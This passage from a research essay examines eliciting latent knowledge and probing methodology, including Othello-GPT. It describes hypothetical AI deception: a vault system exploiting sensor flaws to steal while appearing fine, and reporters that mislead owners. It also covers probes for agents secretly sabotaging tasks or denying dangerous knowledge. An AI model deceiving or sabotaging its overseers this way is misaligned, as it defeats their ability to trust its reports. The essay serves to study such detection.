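Demski hoped that level 1 might make the translator easier to find. His example is someone who believes that water consists of tiny demons, but whose predictions about water all agree with chemistry. This person knows the chemistry at level 2, because a slightly different version of them could probably answer questions as a chemist would, but not at level 1, because they don't realize they know it.

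This stricter standard might be enough to deal with deception. Demski argued that a system can deceive an owner about the diamond only if it knows that a version of itself could tell the truth. A reporter that revealed only what the predictor knows that it knows could then expose the deception, even if it missed much else. But Demski had no formal definition of level 1, and the standard wouldn't cover every misleading answer. A human simulator misleads the owner by repeating what a person would believe, whether or not anything in the system represents that a better answer is available.

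### Facts that a plan depends on

L-knowledge may also exclude something that the predictor knows. Demski worried about this most in cases where a system uses a fact against its owner. In his example, the SmartVault exploits an undetectable weakness in its sensors and launches the diamond into space. Everything looks fine until someone goes inside and finds the building empty. He called this malign use of latent knowledge and contrasted it with malign negligence, where a burglar fools the sensors and the system has the information to stop the theft but does nothing, because its reward stays the same.

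L-knowledge suits cases of negligence fairly well. People want to say that the system could have taken the theft into account, and if the theft is L-known for a low *L*, a closely related version of the system would have. For malign use, Demski conjectured that if a system has planning-knowledge of a fact, it also L-knows that fact for some fairly low *L*. A system has planning-knowledge of a fact if its plans rely on that fact in an important way, so that it would have acted differently, towards similar ends, had the fact been different. If the conjecture is true, a reporter that revealed everything the system L-knows would reveal every fact a harmful plan relied on.

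Demski didn't prove this conjecture, but there is a reason to find it plausible. If a vault always takes one action when the guard is present and another when the guard is away, the action alone is enough for a program to tell whether the guard is present. This requires a short rule that matches actions to facts, and a sophisticated planner may not follow one. The conjecture also seems to need the relaxed version of L-knowledge. A vault that is 95% sure the guard is away may well act on that belief, but any program that then reported the guard's absence would sometimes be wrong.

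Christiano, commenting on Demski's proposal, preferred ARC's condition that a model must use a fact to lower its loss. He thought this set a weaker requirement for a reporter than level 2, though he said he might have misunderstood the levels. ARC's requirement is weaker only if every fact that a model uses also takes little work to read out, which is close to Demski's conjecture.

### How large a reporter may need to be

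Christiano also doubted that the problem becomes hopeless when translation can be arbitrarily complex. What matters, in his view, is how complex the translator is relative to the predictor. A translator might always have 0.1% of its predictor's complexity. It would then grow without limit as predictors grew, but training the two together would never be much harder than training the predictor alone. If knowledge is whatever the predictor uses to lower its loss, he saw some hope of a general limit:

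*C*(translator) ≤ *C*(the part of the predictor that lowers its loss) + *C*(the human's model)

Here *C* stands for complexity, and the last term doesn't grow with the predictor.

The SERI MATS post replies that this limit covers only what the predictor represents explicitly. It leaves out questions the reporter has to work out for itself, such as whether the diamond is inside the walls. There are endlessly many such questions, and answering them can take arbitrarily long calculations. Restricting the reporter to explicit facts might make it useless, but without that restriction it could be arbitrarily complex. The post also objects to relying on Christiano's definition of knowledge, partly because a predictor might lower its loss with rough heuristics and so count as knowing more than people would ordinarily say it does.

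The diamond and the walls are not much of a problem for Christiano's limit. Anyone's model of the world already includes what it means for one thing to be inside another, so the comparison belongs to the last term. Questions that need long deductions are harder to fit within the limit, because even a short description of human reasoning can take a very long time to run. But few people would insist that the predictor knew the answers, and a cut-off on L-knowledge is one way to exclude such questions. Christiano was similarly wary of arguments that the problem is impossible, because they often depend on cases where it isn't clear that the model knows the answer.

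Even if there is a limit on the reporter's work for each question, there is an overall limit only if the list of questions is fixed. That list may not need to be very long. Christiano and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people who look safe on camera are actually safe or whether, for instance, the camera is pointing at a moving picture of them. They didn't need the reporter to explain technology that nobody understands.

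Knowing the translator's maximum size doesn't show how to select it. The SERI MATS post retells an argument by Leo Gao, who has also worked on the problem. Training examples rule out some reporters, and a rule chooses among the rest. People label the examples, and they can't tell apart situations that look the same to them. Two predictors might forecast the same video even though the first has worked out that a thief replaced the diamond with a screen and the second has not. A reporter that translates correctly for the second predictor might, according to the post, act as a human simulator for the first. A rule that ignores the predictor would then choose the wrong reporter for one of them. Penalties that depend only on the reporter's structure would therefore fail, whatever the limit on its size.

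The argument seems hasty. As a commenter pointed out, a reporter trained on one predictor would probably produce nonsense when attached to another, rather than simulate a human. It would then fail the training questions, so training does partly take the predictor into account. Gao's argument is stronger if the two predictors are internally similar on every training example and differ only in cases that people can't label.

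Gao also worried that the translator might never form. If no training example requires a translator, training does not push the model to develop one, and it makes little difference whether the model understands what people are asking. He compared this with a room containing a person and a computer that simulates every molecule to forecast what a camera will show. The person may understand that the owner is asking about the real diamond but have no way to find it among the molecules. In Demski's terms, the answer is in the trace, but its score is very high. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses the related risk that people may be unable to tell good predicted outcomes from ones that only look good.

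In practice, predictors might use concepts close enough to human ones to keep translators fairly simple. Gao had become less confident of this, because an ideal predictor would eventually do something more like simulating molecules, and dangerous models might already be past the point where their concepts match human ones. Alternatively, people might be able to do enough science to understand whatever the predictor understands, but then they would need a reporter only to save effort.

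### Whether over-reporting is harmless

Demski thought a definition of knowledge could be too broad without compromising safety. The danger is that the predictor knows something people don't. If all real knowledge is also L-knowledge, a reporter that reveals all the L-knowledge is at least as informative as a direct translator. It may sometimes reveal a truth the predictor had missed, but Demski didn't consider that a problem.

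ARC's goal allows a reporter to do some reasoning of its own. Christiano and colleagues wanted to modify a model so that it could answer questions while running about as fast as before and doing its original task about as well. They also wanted it never to give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. An answer that is better than anything the model knew meets these conditions, as long as the extra reasoning doesn't take too long.

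A reporter that works out truths the predictor hasn't can help someone decide whether to carry out a plan. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor represents the position of every heavy cabinet in the room, but hasn't worked out that a proposed plan will topple them onto the diamond. A reporter that works this out may save the diamond.

After a theft, however, the same kind of deduction could mislead an investigator. A reporter might correctly deduce from the trace that the plan was bound to leave the vault empty, even though the system never drew that conclusion. The investigator might then mistake an accident for sabotage, which calls for a different remedy. The investigator would learn more by changing the facts and checking whether the plan changes too, which is the test in Demski's definition of planning-knowledge.

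Over-reporting can also make honest mistakes look like lies. Suppose a system makes 1,000 false statements about the vault and had worked out the truth in 50 of those cases. A reporter deduces the truth from the trace in 400 cases, including those 50. Anyone who treated the reporter's answers as a record of what the system knew would accuse it of lying in all 400 cases, and 350 of the accusations would be wrong. Lowering *L* might not help much, because a short program may be enough to deduce something the system overlooked, while reading off a fact the system did work out may take a long one.

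Demski's argument also assumes that the extra answers are true. A program that establishes L-knowledge is right by definition whenever it answers, but a trained reporter may be wrong, and people can check it only on questions they can answer themselves. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that a reporter that does its own reasoning may fail on harder questions even if its training labels are perfect and it hasn't learned to tell people what they want to hear.

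A reporter's correct answer may therefore be a poor reason to trust its next one when the predictor didn't have that answer. If a reporter gets 1,000 test questions right but deduced 900 of the answers by itself, only the other 100 are evidence that it can read the predictor. People would be relying on that ability for questions too hard for the reporter's own reasoning.

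## Part-of-speech probes and the case for linear readouts

Researchers who study language ran into a version of this problem two years before ARC wrote about the SmartVault. They trained probes to predict grammatical properties from language models' activations, to find out what the models learn about grammar. The probes were often very accurate. But a probe is trained on labelled examples, so it could learn the grammar itself and use the activations only to identify the word.

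Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe could do that. They worked with ELMo, a 2018 language model that represents each word in a sentence as 1,024 numbers, which depend on both the word and the words around it. Their main task was to label each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, using 45 tags.

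### Testing a probe on arbitrary labels

For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag, keeping each tag about as common as in the real task, and used it wherever the word appeared. If "river" drew the tag for adverbs, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. It can only guess the tags of words that weren't in its training data.

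A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons, which are small neural networks with one or more hidden layers between the input and the answer. These layers let a probe learn rules that no weighted sum can express. All the probes in the table read the same layer of ELMo, and the approximate weight counts are calculated from the probes' dimensions.

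| Probe | Weights | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 46,000 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 11,000 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 1,069,000 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 11,000 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the full linear probe with one that has 1,000 hidden units adds 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random tags. A probe that can memorize random tags this well could also get most of the real tags by memorizing, since many words nearly always have the same part of speech. The linear probe is almost as accurate on the real tags and much less able to memorize, so its accuracy is better evidence about ELMo.

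This argument is about what the larger probe could have done, since accuracy on random tags doesn't show how a probe solved the real task. The linear probe has plenty of capacity too, as it got 71.2% of the random tags right. Capacity also depends on more than the number of weights. The two smallest probes have about the same number, but the one with hidden units learned far more of the random tags.

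The probes' mistakes are more direct evidence. The larger probe often tagged words in names, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns when the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe had itself combined two separate clues, that the word was part of a name and that it looked plural. If so, the probe added a small inference of its own, and that inference was wrong. The linear probe made this mistake much less often, though it was worse at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment".

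Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). The higher accuracy may not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better, because that layer is closer to the input and individual words may be easier to identify from it.

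Hewitt and Liang did not insist on linear probes for every task. They also trained probes to find the word each word depends on grammatically. A simple probe, which scored pairs of words using weighted products of their activations, reached 89.0% accuracy. A probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9%, but its selectivity was 1.9, compared with 6.6 for the simpler probe. They allowed that the simpler probe might miss some of what ELMo represents about sentence structure, in which case a larger one could be the better choice.

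### Why limiting the probe may only hide information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. They took the purpose of probing to be estimating mutual information, which is how much the activations *R* reduce uncertainty about the tag *T*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

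Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about *T*, in bits, before seeing the activations, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate *H*(*T* | *R*) directly, but a probe's average error in bits can't be lower than it. Subtracting that error from *H*(*T*) therefore gives a lower limit on the mutual information.

For English and the language model BERT, *H*(*T*) was 3.61 bits and the best probe's error was 0.23 bits, so the activations contain at least 3.38 bits of information about a word's tag. A deliberately weakened probe with an error of 0.50 bits would give a lower bound of 3.11 bits, which is still correct but further from the true value. On this view there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it, and Pimentel and colleagues called Hewitt and Liang's choice between the two a false dichotomy.

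They then used the same framework to cast doubt on probing itself. BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so by the data-processing inequality the activations can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. They also don't contain less if no two sentences produce the same activations, because someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the sentence from them. (The argument ignores the limited precision with which computers store numbers.) A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about language and nothing in particular about BERT.

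In the SmartVault, mutual information would count everything that the predictor's state gives evidence for, as Demski's level 3 does. So although Pimentel and colleagues are right about mutual information, it is a poor measure of knowledge.

Their experiments also showed the limits of real probes. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information as any such vector, because they identify the word as well as its context. But BERT did better on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the estimate from BERT was 0.13 bits lower than the one from fastText, which is impossible for true mutual information. The estimate was lower because the probes had more trouble extracting information from BERT. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should concentrate on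 defining ease of extraction, though they didn't offer a definition.

They also objected to control tasks because the best possible model for random word labels is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that memorize badly, even though learning a language involves memorizing many words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) prompted a language model to produce the tags instead of attaching a separate classifier. This method got 74.48% of the random tags right, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questioned the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

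### Measuring how easy extraction is

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a definition that takes the observer's limits into account. Let V be the set of probes an observer may use. The uncertainty that remains about *Y* after seeing *X* is

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*(*Y* | *X*) for any probe *f* in V

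where *f*(*Y* | *X*) is the probability that the probe gives to the right answer. Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

For example, suppose the best permitted probe gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 50% without the activations and 90% with them. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.15, so the activations contain about 0.85 bits of usable information. If V includes every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information.

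Computation can create usable information, although it can't create mutual information. Xu and colleagues give an example much like Demski's encrypted book, in which decrypting a message creates usable information for an observer that can't break the cipher, even though nothing is added from outside. A predictor may do something similar when it turns raw footage into a representation of where the diamond is. Probing its later layers therefore makes sense, because facts that were very hard to extract from the input may be accessible there.

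The definition doesn't determine which probes belong in V, so someone has to decide how much work a reporter may do, just as with the limit *L* in Demski's L-knowledge. Xu and colleagues give a practical reason to keep V small, since estimates from limited examples are more reliable when the permitted probes are simple. Researchers still use their definition. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can contain a lot of information about something but very little that a linear probe can use.

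Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, let the probe be large but counted its complexity against it. They imagined that Alice and Bob both have a model's activations, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe helps because it lets Bob predict most of them. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message has to account for that as well.

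One of their methods adds the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the number needed to correct its predictions. In the other, Alice sends a small batch of labels in full, she and the receiver train the same probe on it, and she uses the probe to compress the next batch. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, so she never has to send the weights. The total number of bits is small if the probe learns to predict well from only a few examples.

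The two methods gave similar results, and both separated real tags from random ones much more clearly than accuracy did. On ELMo's first contextual layer, a large probe reached 97.5% accuracy on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones. The real tags took 85 kilobits to send under the method that counts weights, while the random ones took 470. That method also removed unneeded units during training, cutting two hidden layers of 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

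Accuracy was even misleading on the layer below, where each word has the same representation in every sentence. The probe was more accurate on the random tags there (96.3% against 93.7%), but those tags still took 267 kilobits to send, compared with 163 for the real ones. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten sizes of probe. The real tags had the shorter description length every time, even though eight of the probes were more accurate on the random tags.

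This is probably the best answer to Pimentel and colleagues among these early proposals, because it doesn't require researchers to limit a probe's accuracy. But it measures how hard a readout is to learn, and a rule that is easy to learn can still take a long time to run. The batch method also doesn't count whatever the probe contains before training, since Alice and Bob agree on its starting weights in advance. This hardly matters for a small network with random starting weights, but a reporter built from a trained language model would start with a great deal of uncounted knowledge about the world.

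### What a linear probe can add

A linear probe can't do much reasoning, but it can combine things that a model has stored separately. Suppose a model represents whether someone's first name is Michael and whether their last name is Jordan. It also represents whether both are true, because that identifies a famous basketball player. A probe can add the first two values and subtract twice the third:

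| First name Michael (*m*) | Last name Jordan (*j*) | Both (*p*) | *m* + *j* − 2*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows whether exactly one of the two names matches, which logicians call XOR, for "exclusive or". The model has no direct representation of XOR and may never need one, yet the probe can report it perfectly. Without the third column, a weighted sum with a cut-off could get at most three of the four rows right.

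Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, found combinations of this kind in a real model and described them in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024). He had set out to disprove a claim by Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind that such combinations are common. Marks gave the language model LLaMA-2-13B statements about the locations of cities. Each began with either "Alice:" or "Bob:", and some contained "not". Linear probes could detect almost perfectly whether a statement met exactly one of two conditions, beginning with "Alice:" or containing "not", even though this combination has no obvious use to the model.

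When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still find the name and the "not", but on the combination they did no better than the 75% they would get by classifying three of the four rows correctly. So probes' ability to detect the combination seems to depend on something the model learned in training, though perhaps only as a by-product. One commenter suggested that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, and that this is enough for a probe to detect the combination. Another tried a similar experiment on a different model and got no more than 75%, so the effect may not occur in every model.

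Stray combinations of features can also mislead a probe on new inputs. Suppose a model stores truth as +1 or −1 along one direction, and the XOR of truth and topic as +1 or −1 along another. If all the training statements are about geography, the two values always agree, and the probe learns to add them. A true statement then scores 1 + 1 = 2. On a new topic the second value flips, so a true statement scores 1 − 1 = 0, a false one scores −1 + 1 = 0, and the probe can't tell them apart.

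Shah thought models probably represent basic features more strongly than such combinations. If the second value is half as large, training gives it half the weight. A true statement then scores 1 + ¼ = 1.25 on geography and 1 − ¼ = 0.75 on the new topic, which is still on the right side of zero. This may be why linear probes often work on new inputs. In Marks's experiment, a truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" worked well on Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" did much worse on statements with it.

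Linear probes can also get high scores from networks that have learned very little. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's trained word vectors through untrained layers, and a linear probe still identified 96.3% of parts of speech, only 0.9 points fewer than with the trained first layer. The word vectors partly explain this score because they already contain information about individual words. But the untrained layers had learned nothing about context, so the probe could use context only by learning to interpret their random mixtures of neighbouring words.

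Voita and Titov ran a similar test with larger probes and a different set of texts. Replacing ELMo's upper layers with random ones reduced part-of-speech accuracy only slightly, from 97.8% to 95.7%, but sending the labels with the batch method took 294 kilobits instead of 192.

### What a linear probe can miss

A linear probe can also miss something that a model represents plainly. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor stores a camera's direction as a single number, *z*, which is −1 if the camera points left, 0 if straight ahead and 1 if right. The camera points straight ahead half the time and to each side a quarter of the time. The owner wants to know whether it is pointing straight ahead.

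| Camera | *z* | Share of cases | Straight? | *z*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | 25% | No | 1 |
| Straight | 0 | 50% | Yes | 0 |
| Right | 1 | 25% | No | 1 |

A linear probe can only put a cut-off along *z*. It can separate "straight" from "left" or from "right", but not from both, so its accuracy is at most 75%. A probe that can square *z* gets every case right. Most people would say the predictor knows whether the camera is straight, since it stores the camera's direction exactly. A probe limited to a weighted sum can't compute this answer, even though doing so takes almost no reasoning.

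Linearity is therefore a rather arbitrary boundary between reading and reasoning, because it depends on how a model arranges its numbers. If the predictor stored *z*² as well as *z*, the same fact would become linearly readable, though *z*² would add no information about the camera. The linear rule is still a useful default because it is strict and easy to state, and because a linear probe's success has fewer alternative explanations.

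### Linear and nonlinear probes for deception

Researchers now train similar probes to detect whether a language model is lying, and larger probes sometimes help. *Telling FIBS* compared four designs on AI agents that secretly pursued a second task alongside the one a user had given them. On most of the larger models, the four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another. But on Kimi K3, linear probes scored 0.89, while small nonlinear networks that read the same activations scored 0.94. Two designs that combine activations from many words and layers both scored 0.98, though part of their advantage may come from seeing more of the transcript.

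The paper recommends those two designs, which makes sense for catching sabotage, but it is less clear what the result shows about the agent's beliefs. The false statements in the training examples contradict something earlier in the conversation, so a careful reader could label them from the text alone. A large enough probe might also learn to look for contradictions.

Another test in the paper makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The researchers chose questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pushed it towards another answer. The transcript didn't reveal whether the model's final answer matched its earlier one. The two designs that read many words still did better than the others, so they seem to be good at more than comparing one part of a text with another.

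Giving a probe more capacity doesn't help much if it has learned the wrong thing. *Beyond Liars' Bench* trained several kinds of probe on one collection of lies and tested them on four others. On the model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, linear probes averaged an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and probes that could also use products of activations averaged 0.42. The researchers then asked the model a follow-up question about its honesty and trained new linear probes on half of each test collection. These averaged 0.93 on the other half. A linear probe could evidently pick out the lies within a single collection, but what worked for one kind of lie didn't carry over to another.

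In one collection, models denied having dangerous knowledge that they did have. The original linear probes scored only about 0.14 on this collection, so they consistently ranked lies as more honest than true statements.

Linear probes also can't avoid the ambiguity that worried ARC and that Mallen and colleagues reproduced with Alice and Bob. A probe trained only where a model is supposed to answer truthfully may learn to track the answer that the task calls for instead of the truth. If both can be computed as weighted sums of the activations, requiring the probe to be linear doesn't determine which one it learns. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that linear probes have reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new examples of strategic deception, but that another study found 0.374 when prompts told the model to deceive.

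Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline and says that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes a property. That conclusion seems too strong. A linear probe for one of Marks's combinations would probably be quite selective, because linear probes are relatively bad at memorizing arbitrary labels, but the model may not use what the probe finds. To show that a model uses information, researchers need to intervene, for example by erasing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

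A control is more informative if it tests for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by learning each activation's position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the success labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their success.

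## The Othello board probes

A neural network that learned the board game Othello is an unusually clear case of a probe doing some of the reasoning, because researchers later identified the step the probe could have supplied. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, so knowing who placed it isn't enough to know its current colour.

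Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from a list of the squares played so far, without being given the rules or any picture of the board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing whole games can't explain this, because a version trained on games with only three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of just 0.02%.

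### Reading the colours

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The table gives the lowest error rate that each kind of probe reached on any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| One hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes, with an error rate of 20.4%, could apparently locate the discs but learned very little about their colours. Always answering "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time, so discs fill about 47% of the squares on average. A probe that found every empty square and guessed each disc's colour at random would be wrong 23.5% of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) makes a similar comparison. A simple classifier that uses who placed each disc but ignores flips gets 80% of squares right, while a linear probe for colour gets only 74%.

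Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* raises the possibility that the probe, rather than the network, worked out the board state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about these first probes.

The untrained network is good evidence against the extreme version of the objection, that the probe works out the board state by itself. The untrained network's activations preserve some information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe had an error rate of at least 25.4% on them. If the probe could easily work out which discs had been flipped, it should have done better. The trained network therefore seems to do most of the computation, but the probe could still be doing a smaller part of it.

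### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", according to whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy. The best linear and nonlinear probes for colour reached 75.0% and 98.7%.

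In hindsight, these labels suit the task better. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, who follow the same rules, so the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move. Nanda and colleagues also found that some of the network's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, draw it only from the current player's moves or only from the opponent's.

A disc's colour follows from whose disc it is and whose turn it is:

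| Player to move | Whose disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Theirs | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Theirs | Black |

This is the same "exactly one of two" pattern as in the Michael Jordan example, so no weighted sum of the first two columns can get all four rows right. The network doesn't seem to store a third value that would make the combination linear, because the linear colour probes would have found it.

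A hidden layer can supply the missing step very easily. Let *b* be 1 if black is to move and 0 otherwise, and let *m* be 1 if the disc is "mine" and 0 if it is "theirs". The disc is white exactly when

max(0, *b* − *m*) + max(0, *m* − *b*) = 1

A single hidden unit in Li and colleagues' probes can compute either of the two terms, so two units per square are enough, provided the probe can also read whose turn it is.

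The trained probe may have learned something messier, but one of Garg's results suggests that it had an extra step to learn. With only about 4,700 training positions per square, nonlinear probes reached 98.5% accuracy on "mine" and "theirs" but 89.2% on colour. The network and the games were the same, so the difference must come from the labels. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had more data and made far fewer errors.

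### Whether the network knew the colours

The probe's extra step is about as small as comparing the diamond's position with the walls. Even so, whether the network knew the colours depends on what counts as knowing.

If the network knows everything its state gives evidence for, it knew the colour of every disc, but this isn't very informative because the list of moves also determines the colours. If it knows only what a linear probe can read, it knew whose disc was on each square but hardly anything about colour.

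The relaxed version of Demski's L-knowledge, which allows some errors, gives nearly the same score for both facts. A linear readout of "mine" or "theirs" for one square uses 512 weights, or 4,096 bits at 8 bits per weight. A program can then get the colour by counting moves to find whose turn it is (ignoring occasional passes) and making one comparison. If this takes another 100 bits, the score rises by about 2%, so any sensible cut-off that counts the first fact as known would probably count the second as well.

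ARC's criteria are harder to apply because they depend on whether the fact matters to the network's task. If we swap the colour of every disc and the player to move, the legal moves stay the same, so colour alone doesn't seem to matter. If we change the colour of one disc and leave the turn alone, the legal moves can change. But this also changes whose disc it is, so the network could respond correctly without representing colour.

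A disc's colour depends on whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, and the network needs both facts. It needs the first to find the legal moves. It needs the second because the four starting discs have fixed colours, so whether they count as "mine" depends on whose turn it is.

The network seems to have represented two facts that together settle the colour, and the probe probably computed the colour from them. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what the board looks like, but someone trying to find out how the network chooses its moves could waste a lot of time looking for a part that recognizes black discs.

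### Editing the board

Both teams also edited the network's activations to test whether it uses what the probes read.

Li and colleagues took a partly finished game and chose a new state for one square. They then used gradient descent, which normally adjusts a network's weights during training, to adjust the activations instead. They changed the activations in small steps to bring the nonlinear probe's output closer to the new board. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers can otherwise recover the old board from unedited activations. In one of their examples, the network restored a disc's original colour one layer after the edit.

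Nanda and colleagues used a much simpler method, adding the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer.

Both teams scored the results the same way. If the edited board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves on that list plus the legal moves missing from it.

| Edit | Average errors if the edit had no effect | Average errors after the edit |
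|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear probe, boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Nonlinear probe, boards that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Linear direction, flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Linear direction, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Every illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so each wrong move counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means only about six wrong moves in 100 test cases. The results on boards that legal play can't reach are especially convincing, because the network can't have seen those boards in training.

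These experiments are strong evidence that the network uses what the probes read, but they can't show whether it represents discs by colour or as "mine" and "theirs". Suppose black is to move and a researcher edits the network's activations until the nonlinear probe classifies a white disc as black. Because the turn hasn't changed, this is the same as changing the disc from "theirs" to "mine". The edit would work with either representation, so Li and colleagues could control the network very well using colour, the less natural description.

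A better test would change only the network's record of whose turn it is, after the network has worked out the board. A network that stored colours would then predict moves for the other player, while one that stored "mine" and "theirs" should make much the same predictions as before.

### Finding the right labels

Before Nanda and colleagues changed the labels, the difference in error rates and the successful edits fitted two explanations equally well. The network might have represented the board nonlinearly, or the probe might have been combining simpler facts.

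When a nonlinear probe works and a linear one doesn't, it makes sense to look for other labels that a linear probe can read. Comparing the two sets of labels can then show what the nonlinear probe may have added. But someone has to think of the right labels, and the first team chose ones that didn't match the network's encoding, even though Othello has simple rules and very few natural ways to describe a disc. So failing to find better labels wouldn't show that a representation is nonlinear.

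There may not always be a single right description of what a network represents. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates the force of gravity, with a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. Someone who thinks in terms of distance would call this representation nonlinear, but Newton's law uses the square.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, confirmed that linear probes on Othello reach 99% accuracy with the labels "mine" and "theirs". They then trained a probe that learns one set of vectors for squares and another for the three possible states, and combines them. It matched the linear probes' accuracy with 56,582 weights instead of 98,304. They suggest that the separate linear directions could be projections of a richer structure. For any given square and state,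 though, the new probe's score is still a weighted sum of the activations, so it doesn't add the kind of inference needed to read colour.

### Disputes about the world model

Researchers often cite Othello-GPT as evidence that a network can build a "world model", an internal representation of whatever produces its data. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a compelling example, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accepts that the network learns a hidden model of the board.

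Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose a stricter definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). A simple function must be able to read the world's state from the activations, because success with a very complex one would reveal little about what the network had computed. To rule out trivial cases, an equally simple function must not be able to read the same thing from the network's input or its output. They also ask whether changing the representation changes what the network does. Othello-GPT does well on these tests when the discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs". But researchers can choose which functions count as simple, and the paper mentions small nonlinear networks as one option, so the definition wouldn't necessarily have exposed the colour probe's extra step.

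Othello-GPT also doesn't rely on its board representation for everything. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often has the right legal moves in an earlier layer than it has the complete board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the board representation still worked in the second half of the game, reducing errors from 1.988 to 0.112. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu likewise found that the network uses its linear board representation only in certain layers and at certain points in the game.

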